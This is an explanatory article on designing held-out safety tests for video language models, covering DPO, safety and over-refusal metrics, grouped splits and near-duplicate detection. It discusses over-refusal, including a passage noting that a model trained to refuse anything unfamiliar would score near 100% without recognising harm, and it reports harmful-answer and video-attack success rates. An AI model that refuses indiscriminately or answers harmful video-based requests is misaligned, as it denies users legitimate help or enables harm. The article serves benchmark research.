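# Testing whether safety training generalises to unseen videos and question types: building a benchmark with no overlap with the training data

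## Safety training of video models and what a held-out test is

A video language model takes a video and a written question and answers in text. People use these models for tasks ranging from sorting footage to guiding robots, but some of the questions they ask could lead to harm, such as how to repeat a dangerous stunt or where the person in a clip lives. Developers respond with safety training, which is further training that teaches a model to answer harmful requests safely. The training set contains a limited number of videos and questions, and users will bring others. Checking whether the safe behaviour generalises to these requires a held-out test, which is a set of videos and questions not used in training. Such a test is harder to build for video than for text, mostly because videos overlap in ways that are easy to miss.

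### Frames, words and mismatched generalisation

Video language models work from a sample of still frames. An image encoder turns each frame into a series of vectors, and a language model processes these together with the words of the question. The sampling can be sparse. *From Evaluation to Defense* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave some models one frame per second and others 16 frames per video, while *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) took eight evenly spaced frames from every clip. At eight frames, a two-minute clip supplies one frame about every 15 seconds, so a three-second gesture can fall between two of them.

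*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists hazards that no single frame shows, such as strobe flashing and scenes that become harmful only in sequence. The list concerns models that generate video, but a model that answers questions about video faces a similar difficulty, since it may have to combine several unremarkable frames to recognise the harm.

Most safety training has used text and still images, and it may not carry over to video. This problem is called mismatched generalisation, a term from Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt's work on language models. Pretraining on huge datasets gives a model broad abilities, but safety training covers only some of them, so the model competently answers harmful requests that fall outside that coverage. *SG-Bench* (2024), a safety benchmark for text models, is based on the same concern that training data cannot include every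 type of prompt users will send. *SAFEVID* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to video, giving the example of a model that refuses a harmful question on its own but answers it when a relevant video is attached.

Sun and colleagues measured this effect by asking 14 models 3,800 harmful questions about harmful videos, once with the video and once without. The share of safe answers from VideoLLaMA3-2B, a small model, fell from 89.3% without the video to 18.4% with it. The average relative drop across the 14 models was 42.3%, but VideoLLaMA2-7B's was only 7.3%.

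Harmful footage explains little of VideoLLaMA3-2B's drop in safety when video is added. The model answered harmful questions safely only 21.5% of the time when they were paired with harmless videos, against 88.4% without video. Some of its safety without video was probably a general unwillingness to answer, since it also refused 15.7% of harmless questions without video, against 0.7% with it. Questions about a missing video often have no good answer, so the comparison likely overstates how much adding video reduces safety.

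Failure to recognise what is in the frames does not seem to be the main cause either. The six models that Zhang and colleagues tested labelled basic attributes of the videos with between 81% and 96% accuracy. Yet they gave harmful answers to 48.3% of harmless-sounding questions about harmful videos, and to 35.8% of openly harmful questions about the same videos. Without any video, the six models gave harmful answers to about 14% of the openly harmful questions on average. The models appear to refuse far more reliably when harm is stated in words than when it is shown in pictures.

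*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026), by contrast, describes a defence for vision-language models that carried over to video. It allowed no successful attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B when the questions were openly harmful, but Zhang and colleagues found such questions easier, on average, for a model to refuse, and the strongest rival defence let through only 1.53%. The gap between text and video is common and often large, but it varies by model and method, so it has to be measured for each.

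### Imitation and preference pairs

The simplest form of safety training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers write or generate safe answers to harmful questions, then adjust the model's parameters to make each token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers more probable. The model learns to imitate the safe answers but gets no examples of what to avoid.

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, adds the missing half. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a way to learn from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Take an invented case. The video shows a woman at a cash machine, filmed over her shoulder, and the question is "Which keys does she press?" The preferred answer declines to read out the code and suggests shielding the keypad. The rejected answer lists four digits. For one such pair, with video *v*, question *q*,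 preferred answer *y*<sub>c</sub> and rejected answer *y*<sub>r</sub>, the quantity that training tries to make small is

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid v,q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid v,q)}\right]\right)
$$

It reads most easily from the inside out:

- π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>c</sub> | *v*, *q*) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the careful answer, given the clip and the question.
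- π<sub>ref</sub> is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model from before training. The first logarithm therefore measures how far training has raised the careful answer above its starting point.
- The second logarithm does the same for the four digits, and the subtraction gives the margin between the two.
- β scales that margin and governs how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.1.
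- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns the scaled margin into a number between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm turns that number into a penalty.

Before the first update, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is one half, and the loss is 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the careful answer and halves that of the digits, the margin becomes 2 log 2, or 1.386. Multiplying this by 0.1 gives σ(0.139) = 0.535, and the loss falls to 0.626. Training averages this loss over all pairs in the dataset, and the gradient gives most weight to the pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round.

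The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely. If training halves the probability of the careful answer and quarters that of the digits, the margin is still positive and the loss falls to about 0.659. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than either. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) documents this in text models trained on pairs in which, for over 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO cut the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% on its own training prompts, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the only aim of the training was to make the models refuse. A falling loss is therefore poor evidence of safe behaviour, and someone has to collect the model's answers and read them to check.

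The labels can also be misleading. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used a language model to check two widely used sets of text preference pairs. In one, PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because "preferred" meant only the safer of the two answers.

Another method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training favours those that score highly under a reward rule. Sun and colleagues combine reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning.

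### From an answer to a score

A test item consists of a video and a question, and a training item also includes one or more answers. A split divides the data into a part for training and a part for testing. The cash machine clip with its question can be a test item if the model was not trained on it. The evaluator samples frames from the video, passes them to the model with the question, and records the answer. Then a judge, either a person or another model, labels the answer safe or unsafe. If the answer is "4, 7, 1 and 9", the judge should label it unsafe, and the item scores 0. If the answer is a refusal with advice on shielding the keypad, the item scores 1. The safety rate is the average of these scores, so 184 safe answers on 200 items give a safety rate of 92%.

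The judge needs more than the answer to tell whether it is safe, because an answer of four digits looks harmless on its own. Potter and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-4o, a detailed description of the video along with the answer, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. If a judge wrongly marked 12% of safe answers as unsafe, a perfectly safe model would score 88%, and two models a few points apart might differ only in how well their phrasing suits the judge.

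Papers use different names for the metric. Sun and colleagues call it defence success rate and count both refusals and harmless answers as successes. Zhang and colleagues sort answers into harmful, refusal and safe, so their "safe rate" excludes refusals. They report 59.1% harmful, 13.8% refusal and 27.1% safe for Qwen2-VL-7B on harmful videos with harmless-sounding questions. The model's safety rate, as the term is used here, is the sum of the last two, 40.9%.

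A model that refuses every question has a safety rate of 100% but is useless. Evaluators therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless questions that a model refuses. For example, "What is the woman doing?" is a harmless question about the cash machine clip, so refusing it counts against the model. Safety rate and over-refusal often rise together. Sun and colleagues' safety training raised VideoLLaMA3-2B's safety rate on harmful questions about harmful videos from 18.4% to 89.5%, but also raised its over-refusal from 0.7% to 13.4%.

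### Why the test items have to be new

Two models can both score 100% on their training items for different reasons. One has in effect memorised the items, storing a safe answer for each clip and question, and otherwise behaves as it did before training. The other has learned a rule, such as never reading private information off a screen or keypad. More tests on the training items can't tell the two models apart, but a new clip of someone unlocking a phone can, because the rule still applies to it and the first model has no stored answer for it.

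Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. A model might learn to refuse whenever a cash machine is in the frame, or whenever a question contains the word "keys". With either shortcut, it would pass a test that pairs new cash machine clips with the old question. The conclusions a held-out test can support therefore depend on how its items differ from the training items, which the term "held out" does not specify.

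Machine learning researchers usually create a test set by shuffling the data and setting part of it aside at random. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, split their text pairs roughly 70/10/20 into training, validation (for choosing settings) and test sets. This approach assumes that the test items are independent draws from the same distribution as the training items. If they are, the average test score estimates how often the model would answer safely on new items from that distribution, with a chance error that depends on the number of test items.

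A random split gives the test set the same distribution as the training set. If one language model wrote all the questions from one list of harms, the score estimates safety only on more questions of that kind, and users may ask other kinds. Kumar and colleagues add separate tests from other sources because earlier work had found that safety learned through DPO generalises poorly to unfamiliar prompts.

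Test clips are hard to keep independent of training clips because one upload can yield many clips that share a room, a face, a camera angle and often a single continuous action. Sun and colleagues started from 64,431 YouTube videos, discarded static ones, cut the rest into 15-second clips and merged neighbouring clips that had the same harmful or harmless label. From the resulting pool of 77,646 items, they drew 46,000 for training and 11,400 for testing, sampling the test items by harm category. Merging leaves fewer clips per video, but a video that moves from harmless to harmful and back still contributes three. If they drew items without regard to source video, a test clip with one other clip from the same video in the pool had about a 59% chance that the other clip was in the training set. With two other clips in the pool, the chance that at least one was in the training set rises to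 about 83%.

If a random split puts videos of the same kitchen in both the training and test sets, a model that has memorised the kitchen can pass the test, which then cannot distinguish it from a model that has learned the safety rule. Wang and colleagues avoid a plain random split. They report that their test set, SafeVidBench, shares no videos or questions with their training set, SafeVid-350K. How well this prevents a model from passing by memorisation depends on what counts as the same video or the same question.

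## Deciding what has to be unseen

Whether two clips count as the same video depends on what the developer wants to claim about the model. A streaming service, for example, might train an assistant to answer questions about a fixed catalogue of films. Its users will ask about moments that aren't in the training clips, but never about a film outside the catalogue. The service can reasonably train on some clips of each film and test on others. The test clips will share actors and rooms with the training clips, but so will the clips that users ask about. The same split would mislead the developer of a general chatbot whose users upload their own videos. That developer needs test clips from videos that weren't used in training at all.

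Before splitting the data, it helps to write the claim being tested as a sentence containing the word "new", because the developer has to hold out whatever "new" describes. For "the model answers safely about new clips from these films", that means holding out clips, and for "the model answers safely about new kinds of harm", it means holding out kinds of harm.

Holding out more than the claim requires weakens the model being tested. To test a model on an unseen kind of harm, the developer has to train it without examples of that harm. Nobody would deliberately release a model with such a gap, so the test measures a weaker model than the one users get. Holding out a few hundred videos from a large pool weakens the model much less, because the remaining videos still cover the same kinds of harm.

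### Eight ways to be new

A test item can be new in its scene category, its harm category, its question type, or its combination of scene and harm categories. The scene category is the kind of place or situation the video shows, such as a forest or a laboratory. The harm category is the kind of harm the question invites, such as a privacy violation. The question type is the way the question raises that harm: directly, indirectly, hypothetically, or through harmless wording that becomes harmful once the video is attached. A combination of one scene category and one harm category is called a cell, such as privacy violations in laboratories.

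| Level of novelty | What the developer holds out | What a good score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New clip of a known source video | Some clips from each upload | Safe answers do not depend on the exact frames in the training clips | Whether the model relies on a familiar room, face or camera angle |
| New source video | Every clip from certain uploads | Safe behaviour carries over to other footage of familiar kinds of scene | Kinds of scene missing from the training |
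| New scene category | Every video of, say, laboratories | Safe behaviour does not depend on familiar settings | Other missing scenes, and new harms |
| New wording | Rephrased versions of training questions | Safe answers do not depend on particular words | Other forms of request, and other harms |
| New question type | Every hypothetical question, for example | The model recognises a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form | Forms that neither the training nor the test contains |
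| New harm category | Every question about, say, privacy | Training on some harms also protects against another | Harms less closely related to those in the training |
| New combination of known scene and harm | Certain cells, such as privacy in laboratories | The model can combine what it learned about the scene with what it learned about the harm | Scenes or harms that are themselves new |
| New dataset | A whole collection that other people built | Safe behaviour survives a change of videos, questions and methods all at once | Which of those changes caused any drop |

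Some levels include others. A video from a new scene category also comes from a new source video, and a question about a new harm also has new wording. But the video and the question can vary separately, so a developer can pair new videos with old questions or old videos with new questions. A model may do well on one test and badly on the other.

Question type needs its own level because models tend to handle openly harmful questions better than harmless-sounding ones, as Zhang and colleagues' results showed. *Video-SafetyBench* (Liu et al., 2025) reports that attacks combining a video with a harmless-sounding question succeeded 67.2% of the time on average. A model trained only on openly harmful questions could pass a test that rewords those questions and still fail on many harmless-sounding ones.

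At every level, a high score is evidence about the safety training only if the untrained model did worse on the same items. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for instance, answered 77% of the standard SafeVidBench questions safely before Wang and colleagues trained it and 96% afterwards, so only the 19-point gain can be evidence that the training generalised.

A single held-out category is also a small sample of the categories users might bring. A model that responds safely to laboratory videos without having trained on any may still fail on kitchen videos. Holding out several categories in turn would give a larger sample, but each one needs its own training run.

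The table also leaves out some options, such as holding out a language. Sun and colleagues' dataset covers ten language communities, so a developer could hold one out to test whether safety learned in some languages extends to another.

### What is new in SafeVidBench

Wang and colleagues built their training set, SafeVid-350K, in four steps:

1. They started from InternVid-10M-FLT, a large collection of captioned YouTube videos, sorted the usable ones into 30 scene categories and kept 12,377 typical examples.
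2. Three video language models described each video. GPT-4 merged the three descriptions into one, removing repetition and details that looked invented.
3. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a language model from Google, received the description, the scene category and the definition of one kind of safety failure. It wrote three questions likely to provoke that failure, then picked the best of them. Wang and colleagues repeated this for each kind of failure on their list.
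4. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a model with known safety problems, answered each question from the video, and its answer became the rejected one. GPT-4 wrote the preferred answer from the description, the question, the rejected answer and a set of safety guidelines.

The dataset contains about 350,000 preference pairs, or roughly 28 per video. Gemini wrote the questions and GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers, both from text. Two different forest videos with similar descriptions could therefore lead to nearly the same question and preferred answer.

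The test set has two halves. Wang and colleagues generated the first, SafeVidBench-Base, in a similar way to the training questions. They included only harmful requests, leaving out the list's failures of honesty and helpfulness, and wrote two questions for each kind of harm in each of the 30 scene categories, 1,380 in total. For the second half, SafeVidBench-Challenge, human annotators rewrote every Base question to be subtler but keep its harmful intent. They hid the harmful goal in a story, used euphemisms, posed the request as a hypothetical, or made it one step of an acceptable task. Some rewrites also exploit details of the video that a model might misread.

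Wang and colleagues claim that their test has no overlap with SafeVid-350K, but the first version of their paper doesn't explain how they checked. The method matters because "overlap" can mean several things. They kept only videos with valid YouTube IDs, so comparing IDs would have been enough to keep the same upload out of both sets. Comparing clip files would have missed some overlap, because two clips of the same upload are different files. For questions, an exact text comparison proves little, because changing one word makes a question count as new.

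Outsiders can't easily check for themselves, because the account that hosts SafeVid-350K on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, lists no other dataset. Wang and colleagues also do not give the number of test videos. Their description fits anything from 30 videos, one per scene category, to 1,380, one per question. A test on 30 videos would be much weaker evidence of how a model handles new videos than a test on 1,380.

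If the claim holds at the level of whole uploads, Base tests new source videos and new questions. Almost everything else is familiar to the trained model:

- **Scenes.** The test uses the same 30 scene categories as the training set.
- **Harms.** The harm definitions come from the same list. Wang and colleagues went through that list for each training video, so the training set should contain examples in every cell of the test.
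- **Question writer.** An analogous process suggests that Gemini 2.0 Pro wrote the test questions too, and a model can learn one writer's habits.

Base is therefore close to a same-distribution test, where the test items follow the same pattern as the training items. A good score supports the claim that the model answers safely about new videos of familiar scenes when the questions are about familiar harms and written in a familiar style. That result is useful but narrower than "generalises to unseen videos and questions" might suggest.

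Challenge goes further with its questions. People wrote the final wording, and some of the forms they used may be rare in the training set. It is harder to say whether any form is entirely new, because Gemini was instructed to write questions that would provoke failures and may well have used hypotheticals and euphemisms too. Labelling a few hundred training questions by type would be a quick way to settle this.

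Annotators wrote each Challenge question from one Base question, keeping the scene and the intended harm the same. The change in a model's score between Base and Challenge therefore reflects the change in the question. That change includes extra difficulty as well as novelty, since the annotators set out to write harder questions, and most of the untrained models also score lower on Challenge.

To test at the level of a new dataset, Wang and colleagues used five existing safety benchmarks, three that pair text with still images and two that contain only text. These benchmarks can show whether the training carries over to other formats, but none covers the case closest to the chatbot developer's claim, in which both the videos and the questions come from somebody else. *Video-SafetyBench* would be a natural candidate for testing that case.

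By contrast, Sun and colleagues drew their test and training sets from the same pool, with the same source and method of construction for both.

### How VideoSAVi separates videos from questions

*VideoSAVi* (Kulkarni and Fazli, 2024) introduces a test that changes the videos and the questions separately. The test measures video understanding, not safety, but the same design would work for safety.

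The VideoSAVi model generates its own preference pairs by writing questions about a video, answering them, criticising its answers and revising them. DPO then trains it to prefer the revised answers. Kulkarni and Fazli took the training videos from the Star, Vidal and WebVid datasets and removed any that also appeared in the standard benchmarks they used for evaluation.

GPT-4o wrote four-option multiple-choice questions for the generalisation test. Kulkarni and Fazli reviewed 200 of them by hand and judged that 97.5% were answerable from the video and 94% belonged to the intended condition. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. TPO and Hound-DPO are two other ways of training video models on preference pairs.

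| Condition | Videos | Questions | VideoSAVi | TPO | Hound-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 300 from the three training datasets | Standard | 74.5 | 71.2 | 69.8 |
| Cross-Question | The same 300 | Complex syntax, uncommon words | 70.2 | 62.5 | 56.2 |
| Cross-Video | 150 unseen, from the same datasets | Standard | 69.8 | 61.8 | 54.1 |
| Full OOD | 150 from another dataset, ActivityNet | Standard | 68.7 | 59.4 | 51.3 |
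| Adversarial | The same 300 | About subtle details | 67.9 | 57.8 | 48.5 |
| Compositional | The same 300 | Needing several steps of reasoning | 68.3 | 58.6 | 49.2 |

"OOD" (out-of-distribution) means that the test items come from a different source or process than the training items. For all three models, most of the drop from familiar videos to ActivityNet already appears on unseen videos from the training datasets. VideoSAVi loses 4.7 points on those unseen videos and another 1.1 on ActivityNet, while Hound-DPO loses 15.7 and then 2.8. If Kulkarni and Fazli had tested only on ActivityNet, they might have wrongly attributed most of the drop to the new dataset.

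The small differences are weak evidence. Distinguishing 69.8% from 68.7% with reasonable confidence would take about 14,000 independent questions per condition, or more than 90 for each of the 150 videos. Kulkarni and Fazli report average drops of 6.4 points for VideoSAVi and 13.5 for TPO, but the individual scores in the table give 5.5 and 11.2, so those scores are a better guide than the reported averages.

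The unseen videos might be harder than the familiar ones. Running the model on both sets before training would test this, but Kulkarni and Fazli did not include the untrained model in this test. The differences between the three methods are informative only if all three models trained on the same videos, because a video is unseen only relative to a particular training set.

No condition changes both the videos and the style of question, although both will usually be new to the model when people use it. VideoSAVi loses 4.3 points when the wording is unfamiliar and 4.7 when the videos are unseen. If these losses added up, it would score 65.5% with both changes, but the combined loss could be larger, because an unfamiliar video might make an oddly worded question harder to interpret. A safety benchmark should test the two changes together as well as separately.

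### Choosing between a same-distribution and a shifted test

The main argument for a same-distribution test is that its result has few possible explanations. Suppose a model answers 97% of its training items safely and 82% of held-out items from the same pool. If the split was random and free of near-duplicates, the two sets differ, apart from chance, only in whether the model trained on them, so the 15-point gap measures memorisation. On a shifted test, whose items deliberately differ in kind from the training items, the same gap could also come from harder videos, unfamiliar harms or a judge that is less reliable on the new material.

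A same-distribution test can't expose shortcuts such as refusing whenever the word "keypad" appears, because a random split puts the same pattern in both the training and test data. A shifted test can break the pattern, so it is a better guide to how the model will behave in use.

Researchers working on questions about still images found that shifted tests can have problems of their own. Their standard shifted benchmark was VQA-CP, designed to catch models that guess answers without looking at the image. In an earlier dataset, most questions beginning "Is there a" had the answer "yes", so a model could do well on them by always answering "yes". VQA-CP groups the questions by their opening words and their answer, then assigns each group at random to the training or the test set. A model that learned to answer "yes" from the training set would often be wrong on the test set, where the correct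 answer was "no".

The remedy created a new pattern, in which answers that were common in training became rare in testing, and vice versa. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) exploited this with a program that ignored the image and picked answers at random, favouring those that had been rare in training for questions with the same opening words. It scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on questions about numbers, compared with 73% and 31% for the best published methods in their comparison. On all other questions, which are much harder to guess, it scored almost zero.

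Teney and colleagues argued that most of the published methods, like that program, relied on knowledge of how the split worked, sometimes without their designers intending it. The benchmark had no official validation set, so many researchers chose their settings by test score, which favoured settings that suited the reversal.

The usual check on ordinary performance then hid the drop in accuracy, because researchers retrained their method on the earlier, more balanced dataset and reported the score of that different model. Teney and colleagues tried this with a simple method of their own that beat every published overall score in their comparison. After retraining, the method seemed to reduce ordinary accuracy by less than 3 points. When they tested the original model on 8,000 questions held out from its own training data, the drop was more than 10 points.

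This happened with an older kind of model that chose from a fixed list of answers, and a safety benchmark has no yes/no balance to reverse. But a safety benchmark may be easier to exploit, because refusing a harmful question always counts as safe. A developer who knows that the test contains only unfamiliar harms could train the model to refuse anything unfamiliar. The model would then score close to 100% without recognising any harm. Measuring over-refusal on the same held-out scenes and topics would reveal this.

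Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same model on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and building future benchmarks with several splits, from random to extreme. For a safety benchmark, this means holding out some source videos at random and some whole categories, then reporting the scores separately, because an average could mask a failure on new harms if the model does well on familiar material.

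The developer also needs data other than the final test for choosing settings. Items set aside at random from the training data work poorly for this because they contain none of the new harms or scenes. It is better to hold out several harm categories from training, use some to choose settings, and keep the rest for a single final measurement.

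## Splitting the videos by source and removing near-duplicates

Comparing video IDs prevents the same upload from appearing in both the training and test data, but it misses copies. A video that has been cropped and re-uploaded gets a new ID, as does a compilation that includes ten seconds of it. A developer therefore has to work out which videos share footage before splitting them into training and test sets.

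### The order of work

The steps are simple, but the order matters:

1. Record the ID of each source video, the account that uploaded it, the upload date and the title. For clips from an existing dataset, record the start and end times too.
2. Link any two videos that share footage. If the claim requires it, also link videos from the same account or of the same event.
3. Put all videos that a chain of links connects into one group.
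4. Assign each whole group at random to training or testing.
5. Cut the clips and write the questions.

Cutting the videos into clips after the split keeps every clip, and every question about it, on the same side as the rest of its group. If the videos are cut first, each clip is a separate file, and a random shuffle can put clips from the same video on both sides. Cutting last also avoids paying for questions about videos that turn out to be copies.

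Missing source records are hard to reconstruct later. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced the origins of all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the standard collection for testing programs that classify time series such as heartbeats and sensor readings. For 65 datasets, they couldn't check whether training and test data came from separate sources, because the records didn't identify the people or recording sessions well enough.

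Six invented videos show how the grouping works.

| Video | Content | Uploader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A man juggles kitchen knives | Ana |
| 2 | The same footage, mirrored | Ben |
| 3 | A compilation of kitchen accidents, with five seconds of video 2 and eight seconds of video 4 | Cleo |
| 4 | A chip pan catches fire | Dev |
| 5 | A chemistry demonstration | Ella |
| 6 | Another demonstration in the same laboratory | Ella |

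The four links are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 5–6. The procedure starts with six groups of one video each and, for each link in turn, merges the two groups it joins. Link 1–2 creates the group {1, 2}, link 2–3 extends it to {1, 2, 3}, and link 3–4 extends it to {1, 2, 3, 4}. Link 5–6 creates {5, 6}. The resulting groups are called connected components.

Videos 1 and 4 have no footage in common, but they have to stay together as long as video 3, the compilation, is in the dataset. If video 1 goes into the training set and video 4 into the test set, video 3 will share footage with the other set whichever one it is in. Only {5, 6} of the 15 possible pairs of test videos cuts no link, so choosing a pair without checking the links would rarely work.

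In a real collection, a few popular compilations can join hundreds of unrelated videos into one group, so it is usually better to remove the compilations. Removing video 3 loses one video but leaves the other five in three groups, {1, 2}, {4} and {5, 6}, which gives the developer more freedom in splitting them. Linking videos by account can also group unrelated videos. It makes sense for someone who films every video in one kitchen, but a news broadcaster may have thousands of videos with nothing in common except a logo.

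Choosing the test groups at random from the small and large groups separately ensures that the test includes both. If every large group went to the training side, the test would contain only videos that nobody had copied or excerpted. Popular footage may differ from obscure footage in ways that affect safety, such as how often it shows dangerous stunts.

Researchers in action recognition, where a model has to name what a person in a clip is doing, adopted grouped splits more than a decade ago. UCF101, a 2012 dataset of 13,320 YouTube clips showing 101 actions, has 25 groups of four to seven clips for each action. Clips in a group can share a background or viewpoint, so the official splits put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. The splits for HMDB51, a 2011 dataset of clips from films and web videos, also never put clips from the same source video in both sets.

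### Two ways for a random split to fail

Skipping the grouping does the most damage when each video has many questions. SafeVid-350K, for example, has roughly 28 preference pairs for each of its 12,377 videos. Wang and colleagues generated their test items separately, but if another developer drew 10% of the pairs at random as a test set, about 11,700 of the videos would appear in it. Essentially all of those videos would also appear in the training data, because the chance of all 28 or so pairs for a video landing in the test set is negligible.

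Making the test larger would not solve this. Even if it contained half the pairs, the chance that at least one of the 12,377 videos had all its questions in the test would be about 1 in 22,000. The test would still measure how a model handles new questions about videos it has already seen.

Splitting at the level of clips can fail less visibly. Sun and colleagues renamed their test from VideoSafetyBench to VideoSafetyEval in the March 2026 version. It is unrelated to Video-SafetyBench by Liu and colleagues. To find videos, they had GPT-4o condense YouTube's safety policies into 19 kinds of harm and write 30 search terms for each, then extended the terms to ten languages. The resulting searches, about 5,700 in total, produced the 64,431 videos. Searches for "firearms" and "violence" can return the same upload, so anyone who collects videos this way should start by removing repeated video IDs.

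Neighbouring 15-second clips were merged based on labels from two models, one that described each clip and another that classified it as harmful or harmless. The clips in the finished test average about 52 seconds. Human annotators agreed with about 95% of the video labels in a check of 1,000 items, but a single wrong label in the middle of a harmless video splits it into three clips, and the two outer ones may show almost the same thing.

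If Sun and colleagues ignored the source videos when they drew their items, each sibling of a test clip (another clip from the same upload) had a 41% chance of staying out of the training set. For a clip with two siblings, the chance that both stayed out was 0.41², or 17%, which gives the 83% chance of overlap. That figure does not apply to the whole test, because many clips have no siblings. The pool of 77,646 contains 13,215 more clips than there were uploads. If the filter for static videos removed nothing, roughly a fifth of the test clips would have a sibling in training, whether the extra clips came from many uploads cut in two or from fewer uploads cut into several pieces. If the filter removed many uploads, the remaining ones must have yielded more clips each, and the share would be higher.

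It is unclear whether Sun and colleagues ignored the sources. In the March 2026 version, they state that they took only one clip per video for each of the three test subsets, which contain 3,800 items each. This rule stops one upload from counting several times in a subset, but it doesn't keep other clips from the same video out of the training data. It could increase the overlap slightly, because clips it excludes from the test remain available for training. If the 46,000 training items were drawn at random from the 66,246 clips left after the test was complete, each leftover clip had a 69% chance of being in the training data. For a test video with two leftover clips, the chance that at least one was in the training data was 91%.

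Sun and colleagues do not mention the source videos when they describe how they drew the training set. Their description fits both a clean split and a leaky one, so it would be wrong to report a leak. They plan to release links to the original videos, and comparing the links for the training and test sets should then settle the question within minutes.

### Finding copies that have different IDs

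Exact hashing is the duplicate check that takes the least compute. An algorithm such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string of characters, and identical files always give the same string. Changing even one pixel changes the string completely, so exact hashing removes repeated copies of a file but little else. Video platforms re-encode uploads, so the same footage downloaded from two video IDs will almost never match.

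A perceptual hash summarises what an image looks like, so small changes to the file leave it mostly intact. Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou (2023), in *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets*, used a common version that works as follows:

1. Shrink the image, which removes fine detail.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine.
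3. Keep the 64 values that describe the coarsest patterns.
4. Write a 1 for each value above the average of the 64 and a 0 for each of the others.

The resulting hash is a string of 64 bits. The number of bits in which two hashes differ, called the Hamming distance, measures how different the images are. Adimoolam and colleagues counted two images as a match only if the distance was zero. Mirroring or rotating an image changes its hash, so they also hashed every image in five other orientations. Each hash took about four milliseconds on their machine. At that speed, hashing eight frames from each of the 12,377 videos in SafeVid-350K would take less than seven minutes.

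Because the hash discards colour and detail, plain images can match by accident. In aerial and satellite photographs, Adimoolam and colleagues found matches between patches of water or grassland from different places, and between blank areas where the satellite had recorded nothing. Black frames, title cards and channel logos can cause the same problem in videos, so a developer should remove them before hashing.

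Cropping defeats a perceptual hash more easily, because it moves everything in the frame. Embeddings, the vectors that an image encoder produces, cope better. Frames with similar content tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which for vectors *a* and *b* is

$$
s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}
$$

and equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction.

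*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) compared three encoders by distorting 5,000 photographs and searching for the originals in a collection of 31,783. CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions, handled crops, mirroring, noise and resizing well. DINOv2, which learns from images alone, was better with altered colours but worse with crops and rotations. Ramos and colleagues preferred CLIP partly because crops and geometric changes are the most common differences between copies in separate datasets.

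A developer can compare whole videos by averaging the vectors of their frames. This detects a re-upload of a complete video but not a short clip reused in a compilation. An eight-second clip makes up 1.3% of a ten-minute compilation, so it hardly changes the average.

Temporal alignment detects shared excerpts by comparing the videos frame by frame. Suppose the test video lasts 60 seconds and the compilation lasts 600. At one frame per second, there are 60 × 600 = 36,000 frame pairs, which form a grid with the test video along one side and the compilation along the other. If seconds 12 to 19 of the test video appear at seconds 340 to 347 of the compilation, the grid contains a diagonal line of eight high similarities. Eight matches in the right order are rarely accidental, though a single match could be. If someone sped up the copied footage, the line has a different slope.

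Finding near-duplicates requires sampling more frames than the eight per video that some models receive. If a re-upload adds a ten-second introduction, eight evenly spaced frames will fall at different moments from those in the original, and none may match.

| Kind of overlap | What usually finds it | What it can slip past |
|---|---|---|
| Re-upload with new compression | Perceptual hashes of frames | Exact hashes |
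| Cropped, captioned or mirrored copy | Frame embeddings | Perceptual hashes, unless the change is small or the search includes mirrored versions |
| Excerpt in a compilation | Frame embeddings with temporal alignment | Averages over the whole video |
| Two recordings of one event | Dates, places and titles, or a comparison of the soundtracks | Most checks designed to find copied images |

Two phone recordings of the same street fight contain no copied footage. Embeddings may still find some of these pairs, since many of the near-identical images that Ramos and colleagues found were separate photographs of the same person or object in a different pose. But if the phones were on opposite sides of the street, searching by date and place is more promising, and so is audio matching, because both phones recorded the same shouts. Whether to link the two recordings depends on what the developer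 wants to claim. A model that has learned a safe answer about this fight could repeat it for the second recording, so a developer who wants to test new situations should keep both recordings in the same split.

Image search is also a poor way to recover discarded source IDs. Sun and colleagues removed any video whose frames had an average DINOv2 similarity of 0.5 or more, so the uploads they kept change a lot from one moment to the next. An image search could easily fail to match two clips from the same upload.

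### Setting the threshold

Every method except exact hashing gives a degree of similarity, so the developer has to choose a threshold for counting two videos as duplicates. The right threshold depends on the encoder and the purpose. Sun and colleagues used an average similarity of 0.5 between DINOv2 vectors to classify a video as static, while Ramos and colleagues required a similarity of 0.95 between CLIP vectors to call two images near-identical.

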